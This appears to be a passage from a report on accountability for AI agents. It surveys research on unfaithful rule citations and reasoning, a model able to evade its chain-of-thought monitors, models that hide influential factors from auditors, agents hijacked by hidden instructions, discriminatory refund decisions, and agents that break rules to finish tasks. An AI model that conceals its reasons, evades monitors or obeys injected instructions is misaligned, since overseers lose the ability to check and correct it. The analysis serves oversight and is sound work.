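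Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, ran this test on compliance decisions. They gave five open models a case and the rule that governed it, and asked whether the conduct complied. The cases covered 20 fields, including data protection, finance and platform policy, with up to 200 cases in each. The researchers then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated field, or changed every "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not".

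Across all the models, only 5.3% of verdicts changed when the rule was removed, 8.2% when it was replaced with one from another field, and 7.0% when its obligations were reversed. The four general-purpose models were 90 to 92% accurate with the rule and stayed within four percentage points of that without it. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, is a model that Meta built to filter unsafe content and that the researchers adapted to take custom rules. It answered "compliant" nearly every time and was right in 51% of cases, about the same as random guessing.

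This doesn't show that the models ignored the rule. Many of the cases were probably easy enough to decide from the facts, and deleting the rule from the prompt doesn't remove what a model learned about data protection law in training. Sadhu and colleagues report that the models tracked the rule closely in the cases where deleting it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. There were between 94 and 187 such cases for each general-purpose model. This is somewhat reassuring, although those cases were selected because the verdict had changed. Neither a prompt telling the models to ground their answer in the rule nor direct changes to their internal activations reliably raised accuracy on the cases where the rule had seemed to matter least. All five are open models of modest size by 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

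Such an agent could cause the refund shop no problems for a long time. As long as R1 resembles what most shops do, a model that works from habit gives the same answers as one that applies R1. But if the shop cuts the refund window in R1 to 14 days, an agent that works from habit would still refund customers on day 20, and might cite the new version of R1 when it did.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), a companion study from the same laboratory, examined what a model's legal citation reveals about its verdict. The researchers gave seven open models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, which protects private life. They then asked the same question about Article 3, which bans torture. In the main comparison, verdicts differed between the two articles in 31 to 59% of cases, depending on the model.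 Rewording the question while keeping the same article changed 14 to 23% of verdicts, so the article had some effect. Across all the tests, which also covered American case law and confidentiality agreements, the models named the correct authority at least two-thirds of the time, and some always did.

Some of the unchanged verdicts will have been right, because a state may have violated neither article. The margins of error are also wide, with 30 cases for each model and pair of articles. In another test, the models changed their answer at most 22% of the time when the name of a precedent was replaced with "Doe v. Roe". That is weaker evidence, since the surrounding text stayed the same and a careful lawyer might also have kept her answer. The most useful result for an auditor may be about when the verdict was settled. The researchers decoded which verdict a model was leaning towards at each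 sentence, and never found it settled before the model had first named the authority. But the models usually restated the article in their opening sentence because the question contained it, so a rule at the top of the reasoning is not evidence that the reasoning depended on it.

### Reasons, citations and judges

The same kind of test works on reasons that are not rules. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models choose between possible answers to a quiz question, mostly films, and explain why they had rejected one. In one case, a model said it had rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the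 original choice.

The overall results were less clear than that example. Of the 387 items in the main comparison, there were 25 where only the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected film and 7 where only the irrelevant sentence did. A second set of three models didn't reproduce the effect clearly. The strongest result didn't involve the stated reason. In a version with six options, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the film the model had rejected by name than to one it had never mentioned. Perhaps any change to the runner-up can change the answer. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision. The testing itself is also easy to get wrong. An early version of Rastogi's software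 misread 17% of the answers it could check, by recording the option that a model had just rejected as its choice, and would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

When an AI system looks up documents and attaches references to its answers, a citation can be correct without being faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A reader who checks the document will find that it supports the claim, even though the system didn't use it to produce the answer.

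To see how a model decides to cite, they asked Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other and checked which copies switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the point where it gave the answer was not among the parts that affected the decision most. Amplifying the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, which suggests that the model can cite and answer through partly separate processes. They tested only one small model on one-sentence documents and did not trace how it produced the answers. If refund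 agents work in a similar way, one could cite R1 because both R1 and the customer's message contain the word "refund".

Companies also use language models to judge other texts, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested what sways these judges. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better, and the researchers varied only the labels saying which kind of system had written each one. When the researchers replaced false labels with the true ones after a first verdict, the judges changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases. Their explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict did not. Telling the judge to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did little to prevent reversals. When the researchers padded one summary with extra words, judges given this checklist were swayed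 more than judges without it.

A stricter procedure reduced reversals to between 5 and 22%. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, the software locked the notes, and the judge then scored the summaries from them alone. Part of the gain probably comes from the stricter judges declaring more ties, which was the right answer for near-identical texts. The study covers only five small models and gives no confidence intervals, but the procedure would be easy to copy. For example, a refund agent could be required to record the purchase date, its source and the text of R1 before it may write "refuse". This would apply the early commitment of trade reports and *Chenery* within a single decision.

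Software can also run the counterfactual test before a decision goes out. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) added such checks to a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. With the checks in place, the score for whether explanations changed accordingly when a critical piece of evidence was removed rose from 0.57 to 0.76, though many explanations were still unfaithful.

### Reading the model's reasoning

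Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer, but research from 2023 to 2025 suggests that it may not reliably show which rule the model followed. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often gave answers driven by a social stereotype and explained them without mentioning the stereotype. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text to see whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others, and often less in larger models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer models trained to reason at length seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

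The reasoning is still useful, since developers monitor it for signs of misconduct and it sometimes reveals them. But it may be getting less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI said that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them, and the company had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A shop that reads its agent's reasoning to learn which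 rule applied is not running an adversarial test, but it is relying on something that nobody designed as a record and that the developer says has become harder to monitor.

### When the rules do not settle the case

R1 is an easy rule because it contains a number. Three kinds of case are harder, and the experiments barely touch them.

Rules can conflict. Suppose the kettle broke in its second week, the shop repaired it, and it broke again on day 60. R1 rules out a refund, but in the UK the Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a customer reject faulty goods and get her money back if one repair has failed. The Act prevails, so a program that contains only R1 would produce a faithful record of an unlawful refusal. To avoid this, somebody has to write down in advance which rule takes priority. Lawyers have general principles for this, for example that a statute overrides a company's policy and that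 a specific rule overrides a general one, but these principles can also conflict. A language model can weigh the two rules without a written order of priority, but it could then cite a rule for either verdict, so the citation would not constrain its decision. A faithful explanation has to name both rules and give the reason one overrode the other. Under the counterfactual test, deleting R1 should leave the refund in place, while deleting the Act should turn it into a refusal.

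Sometimes no rule applies, as when a customer who paid with a gift voucher wants cash and neither R1, R2 nor R3 mentions vouchers. A program then applies the default its developer chose, and the record "no rule matched, default refusal" is truthful but unhelpful. A language model instructed to cite a rule will probably cite the nearest one. Sadhu, Arora and Seth observe that their models named an authority so reliably partly because the prompt told them to. American lenders did something similar when they ticked the closest box on the sample form. The form for a decision therefore needs a "no rule covers this" entry, and cases marked this way should go to a person whose answer can become a rule.

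Vague rules are the hardest to check. Suppose R1 allowed refunds "within a reasonable time". Code can't apply this until somebody picks a number, and if an employee picks 30 days, that becomes the real rule and she should have to defend it. A language model can apply the phrase directly, but deleting or swapping the rule tells a tester little about whether the model applied it well. Varying the facts is more informative. The tester can ask about day 25, day 35 and day 90, or about a kettle and a carton of milk, and see whether the verdicts change in a sensible order and stay the same when only the wording changes. There is reason to doubt that they would, since Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Purushothama and colleagues that language models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable across differently worded prompts. Courts made "reasonable" workable by deciding thousands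 of cases and having to explain departures from earlier ones. An agent could do some of this by citing the past refunds it treated as comparable, which a reviewer could then look up.

### Is a justification enough?

One could object that the forum never needed the true cause. An appeal court doesn't ask how the trial judge reached her decision. Even if she started with a hunch and found the precedents later, her judgment stands if the written reasons hold up. By the same standard, the customer who asked on day 35 has no grounds for complaint, because R1 allows 30 days and anyone can check both the rule and the date. What the shop owed her doesn't depend on whether the agent actually followed R1.

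For a single decision under a precise rule, this view seems right. It is also convenient, because checking a justification takes one calculation, while testing faithfulness takes repeated runs and access to the system. Strictly requiring a causal explanation could do harm if a shop had to withdraw a correct refusal because it couldn't prove what happened inside the model. The *Chenery* principle fits this view fairly well, since courts look behind an agency's stated reasons only when something looks badly wrong, as with the census question.

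The argument gets weaker when there are many decisions. Suppose 200 customers ask for refunds after day 30, and the agent sometimes waives R1 as a goodwill gesture. It refunds 40 of the 100 customers whose names suggest one ethnic group and 10 of the 100 whose names suggest another. It refuses the other 150 requests, correctly citing R1 each time. A forum that examined any one of these refusals, or all 150 in turn, would find nothing wrong. The discrimination appears only when someone compares the refund rates of the two groups.

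Testing the cited rule would also miss the effect of the customer's name, which the agent never mentioned in its explanations. If R1 allowed 60 days, all 150 refusals would become refunds, so R1 passes the test even though the name also contributed to some refusals. To detect that effect, the tester has to change a factor the agent didn't cite, by rerunning the 90 refusals from the second group with names from the first. If the agent treats them as it treated the first group, about 30 should become refunds.

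Each check takes several runs, which raises the problem of which unmentioned factors to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this problem as a game in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, as a number between 0 and 1. An auditor checks some factors by replacing each a few times and measuring how often the answer changes, then penalises the squared difference between the reported and measured influence. In their example, a model chooses a punctual white man for a job over a more experienced black woman who arrived five minutes late. Changing the candidate's identity does not change the choice, so identity has an influence of 0. Removing the punctuality requirement reverses the choice, so the requirement has an influence of 1.

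An auditor with a small budget will tend to spend it on the factors that the model reported as important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards concealment. Reporting a factor truthfully lowers the model's score slightly on average, because a count from three trials is noisy, while a factor reported as 0 is never checked and doesn't lower the score. In their simulation, an agent that maximised its score reported 63% of factors at their true influence and the rest as zero. When the auditor reserved 10% of the budget for checks that ignored the report, truthful reporting rose to about 98%.

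A 10% reserve is not enough in every case. By the paper's formula, if two of five factors each change the answer half the time and the auditor runs three trials per check, the expected penalty is 0.013 for hiding both and 0.078 for reporting them truthfully, even with the 10% reserve. The reserve would have to reach about 45% before truthful reporting had a lower expected penalty than hiding everything. The smaller share probably sufficed in the simulation because most factors there changed the answer either always or never, which removes the noise. Real models followed the incentive almost without exception when the prompt listed the payoffs, but much less when they had to work it out from a description of the rules, so the immediate danger is modest. Checking only the cited factors is still a mistake, because an influence that nobody reports, such as a name, would never be checked.

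AI systems can also give unequal explanations for the same correct decision. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models identical scenarios with a fixed decision, changed only the person's name or another demographic detail, and asked for a justification. In half of the 400 pairs, the two explanations differed in length by more than 13 words. The study counted differences in either direction, so almost any change of wording would register, and its very strong significance figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper's opening example still raises a fair concern. One rejected applicant is told which experience to gain before reapplying, while another with the same record is told only that she doesn't meet the requirements. Both explanations would pass a check against the rule.

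Justification also falls short when the forum wants to change something. If the agent really refused because of earlier claims, a customer told only that she was five days late will be puzzled when it refuses her again on day 10, and a developer who edits R1 in response to complaints will find that little changes. Where the rule is vague, checking the decision against it can't support the argument, because both answers can count as "reasonable".

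It seems sensible to require a checkable justification for every decision and to test what caused the decision in a sample of cases. The sample should include refunds as well as refusals, and the tests should cover factors that no explanation mentions.

### Officials rationalise too

People are not obviously better than language models at saying which rule they followed. Rastogi cites an experiment in which participants chose between photographs of faces and then received the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified a choice they had never made. Similarly, a clerk who refuses a late refund may sincerely but wrongly believe that she always enforces R1. Institutions have long dealt with this problem by judging officials on written reasons, letting others question them, and sending out pairs of applications that differ only in the name to see who gets an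 interview.

An AI system is easier to test than a clerk. If a shop has kept the inputs and the exact version of its agent, it can rerun a customer's case many times with a different name and see whether the decision changes. It can't do this with a clerk, who would remember the first case. This helps with accountability, but a customer or regulator depends on the shop, which controls the system, to run the test or let someone else run it.

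The clerk can also lose her job for inventing a reason, and the next customer may meet a colleague who doesn't share her prejudices. If the agent treats customers with some names worse than others, it will probably do so in every conversation, while still citing R1 correctly.

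## Who is the responsible party when an AI agent acts?

Suppose the refund agent pays £90 to a fraudster who has obtained a real customer's order number. The purchase was 12 days old, so the agent applied R1 correctly. When the customer asks for her refund and learns that the money has gone, she will want to know who is responsible. The four usual candidates each controlled something different.

| Party | What they controlled | What they did not control |
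| --- | --- | --- |
| User, who gives the agent its task (here the fraudster) | The request and the facts in it | The rules, the tools and the model |
| Approving employee | A yes or no on refunds above £200 | Smaller refunds, and what the agent showed her |
| Deployer (the shop) | The rules, the agent's access to money, and whether to use an agent at all | How the model interprets an instruction |
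| Developer | The software, its testing and its updates | The shop's rules, and what customers write |

Users bear more responsibility when the agent is their own. Someone who sends a personal assistant to buy a plane ticket chooses the task and lets it use her card, so her position is closer to the shop's than to a customer's. There may also be more than one developer, because many agents run on a language model that another company trained.

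To the customer, the shop is the obvious party to ask. She dealt with the shop, which chose to let an agent handle refunds and decided how much money the agent could access. A Canadian tribunal reached the same conclusion in the best-known decision on the question.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week of the first booking. The airline refused because its policy, which was on a web page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

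In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference between the fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

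The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care as well as a false statement. Although the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, Rivers found a lack of care because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another, or why they should have to check one against the other. A company with thorough test records might argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a customer in Moffatt's position could then lose.

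The decision carries limited legal weight because it doesn't bind other courts, and neither side appears to have had a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The facts also made it an easy case, because the chatbot only gave information and did so on the website of the company Moffatt was suing. It is harder to determine who authorised what when an agent moves money or passes part of its task to another company's agent.

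### How an agent's authority is recorded

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to give it an employee's password. If the agent then sends £90, the payment service records that the employee sent it, and nobody can later tell her payments from the agent's. *Back to the Future*, a paper by two NIST staff members, warns that this sharing of credentials has become common and leaves gaps in accountability. It says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it.

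First, the shop gives the agent an identity. One standard for this is SPIFFE, which gives a running program a name and a cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity to other software. The payment service can then distinguish the shop's refund agent from an employee.

The second step is a credential that names the person the agent acts for. Most systems would build this on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. A server issues a token, a small signed file that lists what its holder may do. A 2020 extension lets a token name both the subject, whose authority it conveys, and the actor, who is using it. If the refund agent's token named only the head of customer service, the agent would be impersonating her. The token could instead name her as subject and the agent as actor.

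The third step narrows the permissions whenever one agent hands work to another. Suppose the refund agent passes the payment to an agent run by a payments company. The refund agent exchanges its own token, which covers refunds of up to £200, for one that allows a single payment of £90 to one card within five minutes. The new token names the payments agent as the current actor and the refund agent as the previous one. The payments agent can't use this token to send £900 or to act on another order, and anyone who reads it can trace the authority back to the head of customer service. The 2020 extension allows this narrowing but does not require it. The NIST staff point to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to ensure that authority shrinks as agents pass it on.

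A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it, and the log will record the thief's actions as the agent's. Protocols that tie a token to a key held by the agent make a stolen token much harder to use.

Most of these parts exist, but nobody has yet settled how to combine them for AI agents. In February 2026, NIST was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last longer than one task, and how to revoke an agent's keys. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has published a summary of the comments,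 is still collecting more, and has yet to release a draft description of the project. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has got about as far. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who come from companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, proposed best practices that apply existing standards, such as OAuth, instead of inventing new ones. An IETF working group adopted the document and replaced it in September 2026 with its own draft, which is not yet a standard.

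Customers' agents are harder for a company to identify than its own. A shop can register the agents it runs, but if a customer gives her AI assistant her password and sends it to claim a refund, the shop may not be able to tell that it is dealing with software. NIST staff expect people to go on sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one.

### One chain of authority, four possible faults

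Suppose the shop has done all this, and its records for the fraudster's £90 show an unbroken chain from the head of customer service through the refund agent and the payments agent to the card. Any of these could still have happened:

- The head of customer service let the agent pay refunds to a new card without checking who owned it.
- The developer released an update that stopped the agent comparing names.
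- The fraudster hid an instruction in his message, and the agent obeyed it.
- The payments company's software mixed up two cards.

The chain looks the same in each case because it shows only that the agent had permission to pay. The developer doesn't appear in it, nor would an employee who had mistyped R1, because neither granted authority for this payment. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes the same problem with hijacked agents, which can approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit log.

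A sequence of individually authorised steps can also add up to something that nobody approved. If a fraudster holds eleven customer accounts and claims £90 on each, no refund needs a manager's approval under R2, and the total of £990 stays within R3. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn of such sequences in *Who Governs the Machine?*. They also see each hand-over between agents as a potential gap in accountability, because organisations rarely state who answers for what happens afterwards.

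Better records would help somewhat. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. The head of customer service intended the agent to repay real customers, but her token records only that it may pay up to £200. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), one of many proposals that individuals have submitted to the IETF, would store evidence of what a user confirmed. An investigator could then see whether the agent went beyond what she agreed to, though not whether she should have agreed.

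The chain is still useful because it shows whom to ask first. The report in Enterprise Security Tech quotes a recommendation that every agent have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. The Senior Managers regime has a similar requirement for each area of a bank. The owner has to account for what the agent did, whichever of the four explanations is true, and finding the right one is part of her job.

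### The employee who clicks "approve"

If a manager approves a fraudulent refund under R2, her name is on the record, but whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on how well anyone in her position could have caught the error.

People who rely on an automated aid often miss what it misses. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. Expertise only partly prevents this. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced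 were right in about 45% of cases and the least experienced in about 20%.

The radiologists could at least see the image, but a manager approving refunds may see only the agent's summary of a case. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the system that acted may also write the explanation and confidence statement that justify its action. If the agent has misread the purchase date, its summary will probably contain the wrong date too.

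The number of requests also matters. Suppose the manager sees 200 refunds a day, two of them wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones. On average she approves 198 correct refunds and 0.8 wrong ones a day, so more than 99% of her approvals are right. She learns that approving is safe and has less reason to look closely at the next request. The NIST staff compare this to attacks in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person taps "allow", but they offer no measurements for AI agents. The closest evidence is from medicine. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were trivial and the doctors were right to ignore them, but the habit carries over to the alerts that matter.

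Data on AI agents is more ambiguous. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. But this works only if someone can stop the agent in time, for example before a payment goes through.

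Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that an approval is too late if it comes after the payment, and they would concentrate approvals on consequential steps that are hard to reverse. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system records what it does, but only 6 clearly described where a person or policy could stop it, and only 4 clearly described whether the check on the result is independent of the agent. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, so the study can't show how many agents lack them.

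The manager can end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators. A light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

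An approval log makes it easy to treat the manager this way because it records her name, the time and the click. She should answer for the refund if the shop gave her the facts, enough time and real power to refuse. If she had 30 seconds and a misleading summary, the person who designed the approval step should answer for more of it. The regulator in the TSB case took a similar approach when it fined the chief information officer for not getting proper assurance about a supplier.

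### Is there a responsibility gap?

The difficulty may go deeper than finding the right person, since perhaps nobody is responsible at all. Andreas Matthias made this argument in 2004 about machines that learn. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could know the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator meets this condition. The manufacturer can predict what the machine will do, and the operator can follow the manual.
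3. A learning machine acts on what it has learned from experience, so neither of them can predict or fully control its behaviour, even in principle.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
5. The machine is not responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

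The argument depends on what someone must be able to predict to be responsible. Nobody at the shop could have known that the agent would misread this customer's message, but anyone who had tested it for a week would know that it sometimes misreads messages. A dog owner can't predict the day on which her dog will bite, yet most people would still hold her responsible if she let a bad-tempered dog run loose. If foreseeing the kind of error is enough, the third premise no longer leads to the fourth. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning in use, while the language model inside a typical agent stays fixed until its developer replaces it, although the agent's notes and the text it reads do change. The shop can therefore test the same model that its customers will use.

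Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that writers had run together four different gaps:

- Culpability: harm occurs, but nobody is to blame for it. The shop and the developer both took proper care, and the agent still paid the fraudster.
- Moral accountability: people lose the ability to understand and explain their own actions to one another. An employee can't tell a colleague why she followed the agent's advice.
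- Public accountability: officials can't explain a decision to citizens. A benefits office doesn't know why its software stopped a claimant's payments.
- Active responsibility: the people who design and use a system don't know what they owe to those it affects, or lack the motivation to do it. Nobody at the shop thinks it is their job to look for customers whom the agent wrongly refused.

Only the culpability gap is strictly Matthias's problem. An organisation can address the others, for example by assigning someone to review refusals, or by not using software it can't explain, as the French Constitutional Council requires of public authorities. A culpability gap need not prevent accountability as Bovens defines it, because the shop can explain the payment to the customer, answer her questions and give her the £90 even if nobody was at fault.

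Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps occur, and that the main reasons for worrying are weak even if they do. This seems right where the harm is financial and somebody will repay the loss. It is less convincing where people want more than compensation. If an agent in a hospital moved a ventilator from one patient to another who needed it less, the first patient's family might accept that nobody was to blame but still insist that someone explain the decision.

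Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He proposed asking what difference each official made and whether they acted knowingly and freely, rather than placing all responsibility on the person at the top or spreading it over everybody. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as a general excuse. The refund shop has the same problem with fewer people. The developer wrote vague documentation, the buyer didn't read it, an employee copied the default settings and the manager approved 200 refunds in one morning. Each of them made a small but real contribution to the outcome, and each can also blame the agent.

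### The Accountability Horizon

A recent paper turns the responsibility gap into mathematics. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of dividing up responsibility can satisfy four minimal conditions, which they call axioms:

- Attributability: a party bears a share of responsibility for an outcome only if its action changed the probability of that outcome.
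- Foreseeability bound: a party's share cannot exceed the probability it could give to the outcome, knowing its own action and whatever else it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party bears a share above some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. For example, the refund agent proposes refunds to the manager and adjusts its proposals according to what she approves. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be divided if the influence runs only one way, as when officials review an AI system's drafts and the system receives no feedback.

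One measure of an agent's autonomy, A, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.875 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.7. If a loop contains several agents, the measure uses the lowest value.

According to an intermediate result, nobody in the loop can give the outcome a probability above 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − A, so the shares of n parties add up to at most n × (1 − A). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, so n × (1 − A) must be at least 1, and A can be at most 1 − 1/n. The paper calls this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

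The smallest case is a loop of one manager and one agent. The threshold for n = 2 is 0.5, so an agent with an autonomy of 0.7 exceeds it. Each party can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, for a total of at most 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 unassigned. Relaxing completeness helps only if the shop accepts a total of 0.6 or less.

The AI agent is one of the two parties here, so half of the responsibility that the theorem does assign goes to software, which can't pay or be dismissed. The manager, the only human in the loop, bears at most 0.3. Larger loops also look better than small ones, because each new agent can take a share. Ten parties with the same autonomy could bear up to 3 between them, far more than the 1 required. This is the opposite of Thompson's problem, in which more hands make responsibility harder to assign.

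The weak point of the proof is the lemma. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody can give the outcome a high probability because nobody in the loop has much information about what an autonomous agent will do. But a person can have no information about an outcome and still be nearly certain of it. If the agent grants 95% of refund requests, the manager can put the probability of a refund at 0.95 without knowing how it decides. In the appendix, the proof for a pair of agents limits the probability to this base rate plus a term that shrinks as information falls. The final bound omits the base rate without explanation.

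The lemma can't be right as stated. A refund either goes out or it doesn't, so the manager's probabilities for the two outcomes add up to 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If nobody outside the loop affects whether the refund goes out, the lemma applies to both outcomes. With an autonomy of 0.7, it limits each probability to 0.3, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. Without the lemma, the 0.4 no longer follows either. If the manager and the agent can each give a refund a probability of 0.95, shares of one half each satisfy all four axioms.

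The foreseeability bound can also assign too little responsibility. If the agent pays the wrong card in 1% of cases and neither party can tell in advance which ones, each can give the error a probability of only about 0.01. The bound then leaves about 98% of the responsibility unassigned, however little autonomy the agent has. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a full division always exists below their threshold. Under such a bound, hardly anyone would be responsible for a road accident, since most journeys end safely. Courts ask whether a kind of harm was a foreseeable risk, and a risk of one in a thousand can be foreseeable.

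The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop affects. That would rule out any effect from the developer, whose updates change how the agent responds, and from the owners who wrote R2. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but those tests calculate the result from the same formula. They acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency, and that nobody has yet measured these autonomy scores in real deployments.

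Restricting the lemma to outcomes that are hard to foresee could repair it. The axioms would still fit the law poorly, because three ordinary kinds of liability violate them and still require someone to pay.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for all the harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and couldn't have predicted it. An AI agent is not an employee, so courts might not extend the doctrine to it, but the tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a similar result by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

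Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without having been careless. In English law, someone who keeps a tiger generally pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was good, and a careful manufacturer can be liable to someone burned by its defective kettle. The usual justification is that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should pay for the resulting harm. That reasoning applies to a shop that uses an AI refund agent to save on staff.

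Joint and several liability conflicts with completeness. If the shop and the developer together cause a single loss of £90, the customer can collect all of it from either of them, but only once. Each is liable for the whole loss, so their shares add up to 2 rather than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga correctly cite this doctrine as evidence that the law does not leave part of a loss unassigned, but the law does this by letting shares overlap, which their axioms forbid. They accept that their impossibility result no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and they leave a theory of shared responsibility to later work.

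A defender of the axioms could say they are about moral blame, not who pays. The missing 0.4 would then mean that some harms are partly nobody's fault. Königs could accept that, and it was true long before AI. The customer would still get her £90 from the shop. Whether the shop can recover any of it from the developer depends mostly on their contract. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a month's fees, the shop will bear most of a large loss itself.

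## Which limits can be enforced before an action takes effect?

The shop may never recover £90 sent to a fraudster's card, so stopping the payment is better than arguing afterwards about who should bear the loss. The shop can write its limits into the agent's instructions and trust the agent to follow them, or put a check between the agent and the payment service. Instructions take almost no work to write, but agents sometimes break them, and a check can enforce only some kinds of rule.

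### Agents that read a rule and break it

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent is asked to pay out a research grant, but the payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent can't contact anyone who could sign, so it should stop and report back.

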